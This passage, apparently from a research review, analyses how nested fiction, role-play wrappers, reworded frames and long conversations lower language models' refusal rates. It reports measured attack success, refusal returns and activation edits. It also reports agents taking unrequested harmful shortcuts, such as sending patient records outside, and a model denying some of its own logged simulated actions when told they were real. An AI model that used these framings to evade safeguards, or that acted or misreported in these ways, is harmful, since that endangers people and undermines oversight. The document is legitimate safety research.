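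Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9% of school mathematics problems correctly. Under PAIR, the rewriting attack that Li and colleagues used for comparison, accuracy among the problems it answered fell by as much as 91%, to roughly 8%. Another test used questions containing dangerous-sounding words, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its own safety training. Some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

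Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation across attacks between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy, so a high N is weak evidence about Q. However, the study compared different kinds of attack and did not vary nesting depth.

Larger Llama 3.1 models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. However, the more recent *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 7.7%. Q may therefore fall less on newer models.

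### From two success rates to an on-target rate

Many early evaluations measured something closer to N than to H. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scored 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden requests, and the scores were usually much lower than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods. The paper argues that most earlier automated evaluators gave too much weight to whether the model was willing to answer and too little to whether the answer was useful.

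Its own scoring rule, as Nguyen and colleagues set it out, applies the same split to a single answer:

*z* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on these ratings.

Studies that report both a phrase-matched and a judged success rate allow a rough estimate of Q, with the phrase-matched rate standing in for N and the judged rate for H. Pu and colleagues report both rates for the DeepInception prompts, which ask for five layers by default. Nguyen and colleagues tested a five-layer version in 2026.

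| Study | Model | No refusal phrase (%) | Judged successful (%) | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 69.3 | 28.1 | 0.41 |
| Pu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 62.7 | 26.8 | 0.43 |
| Pu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 59.6 | 25.3 | 0.42 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 36.4 | 20.3 | 0.56 |
| Pu and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 40.1 | 23.9 | 0.60 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 48 | 30 | 0.63 |
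| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 78 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 72 | 50 | 0.69 |

In Pu and colleagues' results, Llama-2-7B scores 33 percentage points above GPT-4 under phrase matching, but only 8 points above it under the judge. Llama-2-7B refused much less often, but a smaller share of its answers delivered the harmful content.

Llama-2-7B can stay on task with other prompts. Two other attacks in the same comparison, one of which used a single nested layer, had phrase-matched rates of 71.3% and 71.8% on this model and judged rates of 64.2% and 65.4%, which gives a Q of about 0.9. So something about the five-layer stories seems to have kept the model from delivering the content, or the judge from recognising it.

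Nguyen and colleagues tested Vicuna at depth zero and depth five. When they sent 50 plain requests, 15 answers contained no refusal phrase and the judge counted 12 as successful, for an on-target rate (Q) of 0.80. With the five-layer prompts, the counts were 39 and 16, for a Q of 0.41. The share of answers without a refusal phrase more than doubled, but harmful compliance rose only from 24% to 32% because Q fell by about half.

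This is model A's pattern, although harm had not yet fallen below its starting point. There is no data between zero and five layers, so it is unclear whether the first frame or the later ones lowered Q. The other two models had too few non-refusals at depth zero for the same comparison (none on Llama-2-7B and four on Qwen3-8B).

All these estimates assume that no judged success contains a refusal phrase, but some can. For another attack on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues report a phrase-matched rate of 40% and a judged rate of 44%. Dividing the second by the first gives a Q of 1.1, which is impossible for a share, so at least two of the judged successes must have contained a refusal phrase. A character's apology in a story could also be counted as a refusal, which would make N too low and the estimate of Q too high. If the model refuses in words that aren't on the phrase list, N is too high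 and Q is underestimated.

Repeated attempts can also distort the ratio. Pu and colleagues list six queries per request for the DeepInception prompts. If one success in six was enough for a request to count, both rates are measured per request rather than per answer. Suppose a model declines 70% of the time and half of its remaining answers are on target, so the true Q is 0.5. After six independent attempts, 88% of requests would have received at least one non-refusal and 62% at least one on-target answer, giving a ratio of 0.71.

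Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by using one response to each five-layer prompt. When they allowed five responses on Vicuna, the judged rate rose from 32% to 66% with no change in the number of layers.

The number of successes at five layers also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues' main judge, a Qwen3 model, counted 56 successes among the 150 five-layer cases, while a classifier trained on human preferences between answers counted none. The classifier was not stricter in general, because it counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge on requests in languages with little training data. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell which judge was more accurate, or whether the classifier had trouble with stories.

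Q is generally harder to measure than N. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared automated judges with human judgements and found that the automated judges did worse on a set of ambiguous answers that excluded refusals. Wang and colleagues checked their judges against 96 hand-labelled conversations, which often mixed harmless and harmful text. GPT-4 identified 99% of the successful jailbreaks, but GPT-3.5 only 63%. A judge that misses more than a third of the harmful answers will underestimate Q, and the underestimate will be larger at great depth if deeper stories are harder to judge.

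### Losing the layers and losing the task

Tests that give models no reason to refuse can show whether they have trouble with deep nesting itself. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used sentences with one to six nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed," and asked questions such as who chased the cat. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

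The decline was close to linear. As the sentences became more complex, the models relied more on plausibility. By the sixth level, they scored over nine percentage points higher on plausible sentences than on absurd ones with the same grammar. Reasoning improved accuracy, though the reasoning traces still contained such shortcuts.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in newer models on questions about nested beliefs. A second-order question might be "Where does the usher think the manager thinks the key is?" Across four models, average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People also found the questions hard, although they could not reread the stories while answering.

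When models got a nested question wrong, they often used evidence for a shallower question, such as where the usher herself thinks the key is. This resembles the gap between requested and realised depth. For test questions, You and colleagues similarly distinguish the number of belief layers a question names from the number of events that determine its answer. One event can settle all four layers of a question, and in an older test only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions depended on four distinct events.

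The difficulty does not seem to be a fixed limit. You et al. also had the models record who had seen what, then used an ordinary program to work out the answers from those records. This raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on fifth-order questions about written stories to 90%, from 44% with step-by-step reasoning. The model could apparently extract most of the information it needed, but had trouble combining the layers.

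These results make it plausible that models also lose track of deeply nested stories, but they do not give a value for Q. Both studies tested reading, whereas a model that writes its own story can choose a simple structure. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) stacked encodings and found that success fell starting at the fourth layer. It suggested that the prompts had become too complex for the model.

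A model can also lose track of the layers and still do the task, as when the usher forgets her lighthouse keeper but still reveals the ending. Q falls only if the answer leaves out the content, and confusion is just one possible cause. A model may follow every layer and deliberately keep the important part vague, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages for risky requests. This would also lower Q, but it would be a safety behaviour and might well persist in a more capable model.

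Testing a harmless request at each depth would help to distinguish a return of refusal from losing the task. Suppose that at depth eight a model included the requested content in 90% of stories about baking bread but in only 20% of its responses to harmful requests, not counting refusals. If the two kinds of request were equally complicated, losing track of the layers would not explain the difference. If both rates were 20%, confusion would be the more likely explanation.

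The experiment would also have to count refusals, harmful compliance and other answers separately, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does for role-play prompts. Eight searches of arXiv found no study of nested fiction from 2025 or 2026 that reports refusals separately at each depth, although one may have appeared elsewhere. There is evidence that harmful output can fall at great depth, but none of these experiments shows that refusals return there.

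## Depth or what comes with it: length, instructions and the number of frames

In Pu and colleagues' sweep from one layer to ten, harmful output rose sharply over the first three layers. It is tempting to conclude that depth itself weakens safety. The argument would be:

1. As a prompt gains layers, harmful compliance rises.
2. Nothing else that affects compliance changes at the same time.
3. So the extra depth causes the rise.

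The second premise is usually unstated and almost always false. The usher's inner tale about a lighthouse keeper makes the prompt longer and adds two characters and an instruction to keep two narrators apart. It may also put more text between the request and the start of the model's answer. Any of these changes could affect compliance.

### Length and distance

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied prompt length without nesting in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated software tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract puts Grok 4 Fast's final rate at about 10%, but the results section puts it at half the starting level. GPT-5's refusal rate was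 very high and did not decrease with padding.

Length alone can therefore raise or lower refusal rates. But GPT-4.1-nano's rate started to climb only after 10,000 tokens of padding, and Grok's started to fall after 5,000. A request for a five-layer story is much shorter than either, so these results give little reason to think that length explains the effect of added layers.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%.

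On GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding placed after the task makes the model attend across a long gap between the instruction and carrying it out. Adding layers to a nested story can change this gap too, because the request may sit in the innermost layer with more instructions after it.

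### Three components in eight combinations

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* shows the effect of instructions more clearly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested the parts of role-play prompts separately on four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and another public collection, HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

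They also wrote four "wrappers", the text that surrounds a request. Each has a persona that gives the model a role and an assignment, a scenario that introduces the request as part of a situation, and a suffix that follows the request with the task, rules and output instructions.

In the first comparison, models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and the collection. They refused 0% to 10.4% of requests in complete wrappers, averaged over all four wrappers.

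Part of that fall could come from a difference in system messages (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The Llama and Qwen models received a short system message with the plain prompts but not with the wrapped ones. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so neither set of prompts included one. Gemma's refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench, so the missing message is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

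Gemma's starting refusal rates are probably too low, because this comparison used phrase matching for that model. In a later test on about half of the requests, a judge model scored the responses, and Gemma refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests.

That later test covered all eight combinations of including or omitting each component, with the same system-message policy throughout. The next table gives the average results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 as percentages, and the on-target rate as a fraction.

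| Components present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other | On-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 | 0.66 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 0.54 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 0.66 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 | 0.85 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 0.86 |
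| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 0.84 |

The components raise harmful compliance by about 4, 5 and 13 percentage points when added to a plain request one at a time, for a total of 22. When all three are added at once, they raise it by 66 points. Each component therefore has a much larger effect when others are present.

The on-target rate is at least 0.75 in every combination with the suffix and at most 0.66 in every combination without it. The persona-plus-scenario and scenario-plus-suffix combinations have almost the same refusal rate, but harmful compliance is 15 points higher in the one with the suffix. So the suffix's output instructions seem to affect both whether the model refuses and what it writes when it doesn't.

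Across all four models, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4. The first two figures are enough to compare the suffix and the scenario on their own. Write H(S), H(U) and H(SU) for harmful compliance with the scenario, the suffix and both. Then

H(SU) − H(U) = 38.4 and H(SU) − H(S) = 53.7.

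Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

H(U) − H(S) = 15.3.

Harmful compliance was 15.3 points higher with the suffix alone than with the scenario alone. Chowdhury and colleagues also report that the scenario's effect was 35.0 points larger with the suffix than without it. The scenario alone must therefore have raised compliance by about 3.4 points over a plain request, and the suffix alone by about 18.7.

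Most of the 15.3-point gap comes from one model, Qwen3-14B. On the other three models, instructions without a scenario were only slightly more effective than a scenario without instructions, with a gap of 7.1 points in the three-model table. Each model has equal weight in the averages, so the gap on Qwen3-14B must be about 4 × 15.3 − 3 × 7.1, or roughly 40 points.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, and no independent human check established its accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction. The 38.4-point effect could be as small as 9.9 points and the 53.7-point effect as small as 17.9, while the persona's effect could disappear or reverse. They gave no such range for the difference between suffix and scenario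 alone.

In a related test on AdvBench with two of the wrappers, the judge labelled the models' answers as harmful for between 32% and 43% of the harmless counterparts when the scenario and suffix were used together. Some of the harmful content may therefore have come from the wrapper rather than the request. An experiment without harmless counterparts would have counted all of it as a failure to refuse.

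These frames are stacked rather than nested, and most of the settings are professional, with the request presented as part of a report, a briefing or an exercise. The results may therefore not carry over to fiction.

Still, they show how easily stacking could be mistaken for depth. Suppose an experimenter started with a plain request, added the scenario, then the suffix, then the persona, and called each addition a layer. Average harmful compliance on the three models would rise from 13.9% to 19.3%, 65.8% and 80.2%. If the persona came first, then the scenario and then the suffix, the figures would be 13.9%, 17.7%, 50.5% and 80.2%. The order of the additions changes the shape of the curve, but both curves rise steeply without a second level of nesting.

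### What changes inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the wrappers' effect in the models' internal activations. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of processing blocks. The researchers averaged these numbers over the harmful requests and over their harmless counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. This difference, or contrast, measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request.

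They measured the contrast at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer. If **r** is the contrast for plain requests and **d** the contrast for wrapped ones, their score is in effect

(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**).

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

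The next table shows the range of average scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the last quarter of the processing blocks. The models refused all the requests in the table when the requests had no wrapper.

| Collection | Refusal with the wrapper? | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | No | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Yes | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
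| HarmBench | No | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Yes | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently at the request itself, whether or not they went on to refuse. Most of this difference had disappeared by the start of the answer, and it shrank more when the model did not refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The pattern is evidence, at least for these prompts, against the idea that a frame works by hiding the harm.

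The models read text in order, so a suffix after the request can affect the start of the answer but not how the model represents the request. The strong score at the request is therefore partly guaranteed. None of the eight combinations includes neutral text of the same length as the suffix, so they can't show whether the contrast weakens because of the suffix's instructions or because of the added distance.

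Direct edits to the activations provide stronger evidence that the start of the answer matters. Restoring the missing contrast there brought back refusals, in some settings for every request that the wrapper had got through. Removing it from plain requests stopped refusals for up to 96.8% of them. But the researchers chose the best settings using the same requests on which they measured these effects, so the highest figures are probably overestimates.

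A later set of edits, tested with fixed settings, also changed how the models responded to harmless requests. Undoing the scenario's average effect on the activations raised refusals of these requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The edits seem to have changed the models' general tendency to refuse rather than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

This suggests that greater depth could reduce refusals, even when the model still detects the harm, if each extra layer weakens the contrast at the start of the answer. But the wrappers weakened the contrast without any nesting, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not test whether a second layer would weaken it further.

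### One layer against several

Pu and colleagues' main results allow a comparison between three methods that use different numbers of layers. BaitAttack uses a single nested task, DeepInception uses five fictional layers, and their own method uses several nested tasks. The table gives success rates on AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | One nested task (%) | Five fictional layers (%) | Several nested tasks (%) |
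|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.4 | 28.1 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.4 | 26.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.2 | 25.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 20.3 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.1 | 23.9 | 97.6 |

On every model, the one-layer method succeeded more than twice as often as the five-layer fiction. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 91.2% and 25.3%. If depth were the main influence on success, the five-layer fiction should have succeeded more often.

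The method with several nested tasks did better than both, but its advantage over the one-layer method ranged from 1.6 points on Llama-3-8B to 32.1 on Llama-2-7B. Repeated attempts may account for some of this advantage. Without them, Pu and colleagues' method succeeded between 41% and 59% of the time, less often than the one-layer method on all five models. But the one-layer method averaged 2.5 queries, so a fair comparison would also need its single-attempt results.

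The three methods differ in much more than the number of layers. DeepInception uses the same story structure for every request, while Pu and colleagues' method searches for wording that works on the target model. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that a prompt with more layers is always more effective than one with fewer, but not the narrower claim that adding a layer to an otherwise identical prompt weakens safety.

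A single frame can be enough even if it isn't fiction. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, placed the 520 AdvBench requests inside a routine, non-fictional task, then asked GPT-4 to judge whether the answers contained harmful content. The last column below gives the results for their full method, which still uses one frame but also rewords the request and searches for a combination that works.

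| Model | Plain request (%) | One frame (%) | One frame, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 95.4 | 86.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0 | 62.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 62.8 |

On GPT-3.5, the frame alone raised the success rate from 2% to 95%, so further layers could add at most 5 percentage points. The same frame had almost no effect on the three Llama-2 models. The depth was one in both cases, so models given a single layer of fiction can range from refusing almost every request to complying with almost every one.

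The Llama-2 results also show that safety can keep falling while depth stays the same. On the 7B model, the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 51.2% between the last two columns, although no second frame was added. Rewording alone does not explain the increase, because the two kinds that Ding and colleagues tested without a frame succeeded less than 2% of the time on every model. As in the role-play experiment, the components had a much larger effect together than separately.

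Those models date from 2023, but newer ones can also respond very differently to requests at the same depth. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5's refusal rate differed by nearly 100 percentage points between two framings of the same 80 claims. With the political framings, it answered only 37 times in 1,600, always when the prompt did not name the fallacy to use. Naming the fallacy adds no layer of fiction, but it may be why the model never answered the prompts that did so.

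Together, these results show that depth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large loss of safety. Depth could still contribute, but when harmful compliance rises with added layers, the cause could just as well be the new instructions, the change in wording or the number of frames.

### More turns can make agents safer

The same problem arises in experiments on conversations, where depth is the number of exchanges before a harmful request. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models between zero and twenty ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files, before asking them to do something harmful with the same tools. They used 400 harmful tasks in 16 simulated settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the models had acted safely.

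Every model produced a larger share of safe outcomes after twenty ordinary tasks than at the start of the conversation. The smallest gain was 8.9 percentage points, for the larger Gemma 4 model (82.9% to 91.8%), and the largest was 52.1 points, for Llama-3.1-8B (5.7% to 57.8%). Well over half of that 52.1-point gain came with the first task. In most cases the gains level off, so the first few tasks matter more than later ones.

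Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the earlier conversation with unrelated text. Safety still improved when they replaced only the agent's replies. On Llama-3.3-70B, it rose by 56 points, compared with 38 for the real conversation. When they replaced the ordinary requests instead, the gain on that model was only 2 points. They conclude that the requests are the main cause of the improvement, and hypothesise that they put the model into a more cautious "agent persona". On Qwen3.5-9B, however, replacing the requests did not reduce the gain.

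A higher safety score could also mean that the agent had stopped working properly. After conversations with unrelated replies, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a separate test of ordinary tool use fell from 82% to 53%, so some of its apparent caution may have been a failure to act. After real conversations, its score on that test rose from 79% to 87%, so a loss of ability is a less likely explanation for the improvement in safety there.

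Hostile turns, by contrast, make responses less safe. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful prompts. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of responses were safe. By the 11th message after the opening prompt, the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 101st it was 15% to 44%.

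The share of safe replies kept falling later in the conversations, even as more of the simulated user's messages passed the safety classifier. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions made further ones more likely. But the simulated user can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly through messages that pass the classifier, and two prompts are too few to estimate the general size of the effect.

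Both experiments made conversations longer, but safety rose in one and fell in the other. They also used different tasks and judges, so the content of the turns may not be the only reason. Still, it makes little sense to study how the number of turns affects safety without considering what the turns contain. The same is probably true of fictional layers. At the same depth, an inner story about villagers who look after one another might affect a model differently from one about villagers who obey every order.

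### An experiment that would isolate depth

To measure the effect of depth, an experimenter would need to change only how the frames relate to one another. The three stacked frames in the cinema example (the quiz, the retired critic and the radio play) could be nested instead. The assistant would then write a radio play in which a retired critic tells a story about a quiz, and a contestant in the quiz gives the ending. The request, the characters and the output instructions could stay nearly the same.

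Let H_nest(*k*) be harmful compliance with *k* nested frames, and H_stack(*k*) harmful compliance with the same *k* frames side by side. The effect of nesting is then

D(*k*) = H_nest(*k*) − H_stack(*k*).

With one frame, the two versions are the same prompt, so D(1) should be zero apart from chance variation. If D(*k*) stays close to zero as *k* increases, the number of frames matters but their nesting does not. If it grows, depth has an effect of its own. If it rises and then falls, the effect of nesting weakens at greater depth.

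Nested prompts may need a few more words, so the stacked and shallower versions would need padding to match their length. Hadeliya and colleagues found that both the kind of padding and its position matter. GPT-4.1-nano did better on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction than when it was random tokens, and did worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. The padding should therefore be the same kind of prose as the rest of the prompt, with equal amounts before and after the request in every version.

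*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used prompts of matched length to separate the effect of harmful text from the effect of how the prompt presents it. Results differed by 30 to 32 percentage points depending on whether the prompt presented the same text as the assistant's own past behaviour or as someone else's documents. A study of nested stories that matched only length and harmful content could miss an effect of that size.

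Each harmful request would also need a harmless counterpart at every depth, to show whether the model was being more cautious, had lost track of the task or was refusing fiction in general. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used a similar control, testing 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three context lengths. A safety instruction made all three models safer on harmful material, but its effect on refusals of the harmless questions varied by model.

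The experiment need not be especially large. It could use 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each in eight versions (plain, one frame, and both nested and stacked with two, three and four frames). With one attempt each, that makes 3,200 answers per model, compared with the 14,624 per model that Chowdhury and colleagues collected. With compliance near 50%, the standard error of D(*k*) would be about five points if the two versions it compares were independent, and probably less because they share the same requests. A ten-point effect of nesting would be about two standard errors from zero.

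The last step is to check realised depth, which is the number of layers an answer keeps separate. Readers should count these without knowing how many the prompt requested. The main comparison should still use requested depth, because a refusal has no layers to count. Keeping only the answers with four clear layers would remove the refusals and make every model look less safe. If a model keeps four layers apart in its answers to the harmless counterparts, the nested prompts probably tested depth four, even if it refused them.

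## Games, simulations and tests as frames

Most experiments on fictional frames add a frame to a request. The opposite experiment is to remove the frame and check whether the model's usual caution returns. Games and simulations suit this better than stories because a model usually writes a story in one go and decides what happens. In a game or simulation, the model chooses an action, something else determines the result, and the model chooses again. A game or simulation frame also implies that nothing the model does affects anyone outside it.

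Suppose the cinema's assistant is playing a game in which it runs an imaginary cinema, and it cancels every booking for the evening to see what happens. The customer then says that the game is connected to the real booking system. If the assistant cancelled the bookings only because it thought nobody would lose a seat, it should now stop and try to restore them. If it carries on, it may not believe the customer, or it may not have been considering the consequences when it cancelled the bookings.

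This goes further than Li and colleagues' direct requests after a nested story because it also gives the model a reason to reinterpret what it has already done.

### A simulated crime and the questions afterwards

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models plan and carry out crimes in a text-based sandbox. The 40 tasks spanned 11 settings and included theft, kidnapping and prison breaks. On each turn, the tested model chose an action for a team of up to four characters. A second model estimated how likely each outcome was, and a program drew one at random. A third model then updated the world, including the guards and police who tried to stop the crime.

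The prompts told every model that it was in a simulation, so the experiment can't show how much that frame contributed to the models' willingness to take part. One measure related to value adherence is how often a model used more force or destruction than its task required, for example by hurting someone during a theft. This happened in 133 of 960 runs (13.9%), with rates ranging from 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1. But a model that thinks the victims are imaginary has less reason to spare them, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat real people.

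Tang and colleagues challenged the frame only after the runs had ended. They showed each model the log of its own actions and asked three multiple-choice questions:

1. Did the model produce all, some or none of three actions listed from the log?
2. Did the user direct those actions, did the model decide on them itself, or did they never happen?
3. Is it credible that a user carried out the model's plans in reality?

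The prompt had six versions. Two made no claim about reality, two said that a user had acted on the plans in the real world, and two added that investigators had records and surveillance data to prove it. One version in each pair also said that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had formed the plan, without saying that the model was responsible.

"Acknowledgement" on the first question means the model confirmed all three actions. "Refusal" means it chose the option to decline or returned no valid answer. Neither term refers to whether the model would commit a crime.

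Six of the eight models acknowledged the actions in 88% to 100% of runs and never refused, whatever claims the prompt contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate, by contrast, rose from 4.5% with no added claim to 73.2% with the strongest combination of claims. The table gives Sonnet 4.5's acknowledgement rate in five of the six conditions.

| Claim added to the questions | Sonnet 4.5's acknowledgement (%) |
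|---|---|
| None | 87.5 |
| Responsibility | 34.8 |
| Reality | 33.0 |
| Reality, with evidence | 16.1 |
| Reality, with evidence, and responsibility | 6.2 |

The statement about responsibility left the simulation frame in place but lowered acknowledgement almost as much as the basic claim about reality did, so the fall is not specific to removing the frame. Sonnet may have responded more cautiously to any question that sounded like an investigation.

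Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer the questions in 91.8% of runs with no added claim and in every run with either of the two reality claims. Tang and colleagues did not test it with any other claims. It also refused most of the time when the log came from another model, so it was not just avoiding questions about its own conduct. But it had carried out the simulated crimes, succeeding in 62.2% of its main runs.

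### Did the models believe the claim?

If anything, Sonnet became less open about what it had done when the crime seemed real, so its refusals are not good evidence that its values had returned. The log was the same in every condition, so the accurate answer to the first question was always that the model had produced all three actions. With the strongest claims, refusals and full acknowledgements made up 79.4% of Sonnet's responses. In most or all of the remaining fifth, it must have denied at least some of the actions, compared with 8% when the prompt added no claim.

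For the same reason, the six models that kept acknowledging their actions may not have been ignoring the claim. They had no reason to change a correct answer. Answers to the third question are better evidence of whether the models believed the claim.

| Model | Credible, reality claim with evidence (%) | Credible, responsibility statement added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2 | 46.8 |
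| Qwen3-Max | 84.0 | 7.5 |
| Doubao-1.6 | 46.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 0 | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 0 | about 0 |

DeepSeek-R1 usually accepted the claim and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did, but all three confirmed their actions. Sonnet's answers changed the most, although it almost never called the claim credible, perhaps because it declined that question too. Haiku returned no valid answers under the reality claims, so its score of zero is not evidence of disbelief.

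The credibility ratings may not be a clean measure of belief either. Qwen3-Max's ratings fell from 84.0% to 7.5% when the prompt mentioned responsibility, even though the evidence was the same. The models answered all three questions together, so some may have chosen answers that were consistent with one another.

A direct test would interrupt the crime halfway, tell the model that its actions were now real, and ask for its next move. Because any interruption might make a model reconsider, some runs would use an equally long interruption about something else, such as a change in the scoring. Other runs would replace the crime with a harmless task, to check whether the model stopped because of the crime or only because it was no longer in a game.

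### Telling an agent that its actions are real

Two studies come closer to this test by telling agents from the start whether the setting is real, then recording what they do. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave models ordinary tasks in which they could take a harmful shortcut that nobody had asked for. In one, a hospital assistant under time pressure could send patient records to an outside service to process them faster.

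GPT-4.1 took a risky action in 20.0% of 400 scenarios when the prompt didn't mention whether the setting was real, 21.25% when it was told the setting was real, and 18.75% when it was told the scenario was fictional and only a test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the claim of reality made the agent give more weight to delays and financial losses. But the last two rates differ by ten scenarios, or 2.5 percentage points. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.8 points, so the result is consistent with no effect.

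Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve current models as controllers of a simulated robot arm. Following the instructions could cause harm because of something in the scene, such as a cat in the path of a microwave door. In early runs, the agents often inferred a frame that the prompt did not mention, calling a baby in the scene a doll and continuing the task.

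Chang and colleagues added a sentence saying that the home and everything in the images were real. Harm occurred in 37.4% of episodes with this sentence and 39.5% without it. This small difference may have another cause, because only the models given the sentence also wrote a short explanation after acting. A stronger version, which said that the people and animals were living beings and not toys, lowered harm to 30.4%. It also reminded the models to look for possible victims, so the improvement may not come from believing that the scene was real.

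In 48.7% of the harmful episodes in the main runs, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. This looks more like failing to notice the danger than deciding it did not matter.

Simply telling the models that the scenario was real therefore had little effect in either study. The models may not have been relying on the idea that nothing was real, or they may not have believed the claim, which was false in both cases. Even when an experimenter removes a frame from the prompt, the model may still believe that the frame applies.

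### Stated values and actions

Models look safer when asked for a moral judgement than when they act. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 judged the risky action in a scenario ethical in 3.25% of cases, but chose it in 13.5% when asked to pick between it and a harmless one. When GPT-4.1 acted as an agent with tools, it took a risky action in 20.0% of cases.

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising risk and refusing to act. Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but only two refused on safety grounds in more than 70% of episodes. Kimi K3 judged 87.5% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 67.4% of episodes. The judging and acting tasks both included the same claim that the scene was real, so the gap does not come from the frame.

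*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, with a moral context that conflicted with the highest-payoff move. The models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff. This result is hard to interpret because playing to win is normal in a game. A selfish move, like a speech written for a villain, may therefore be weak evidence of a model's values.

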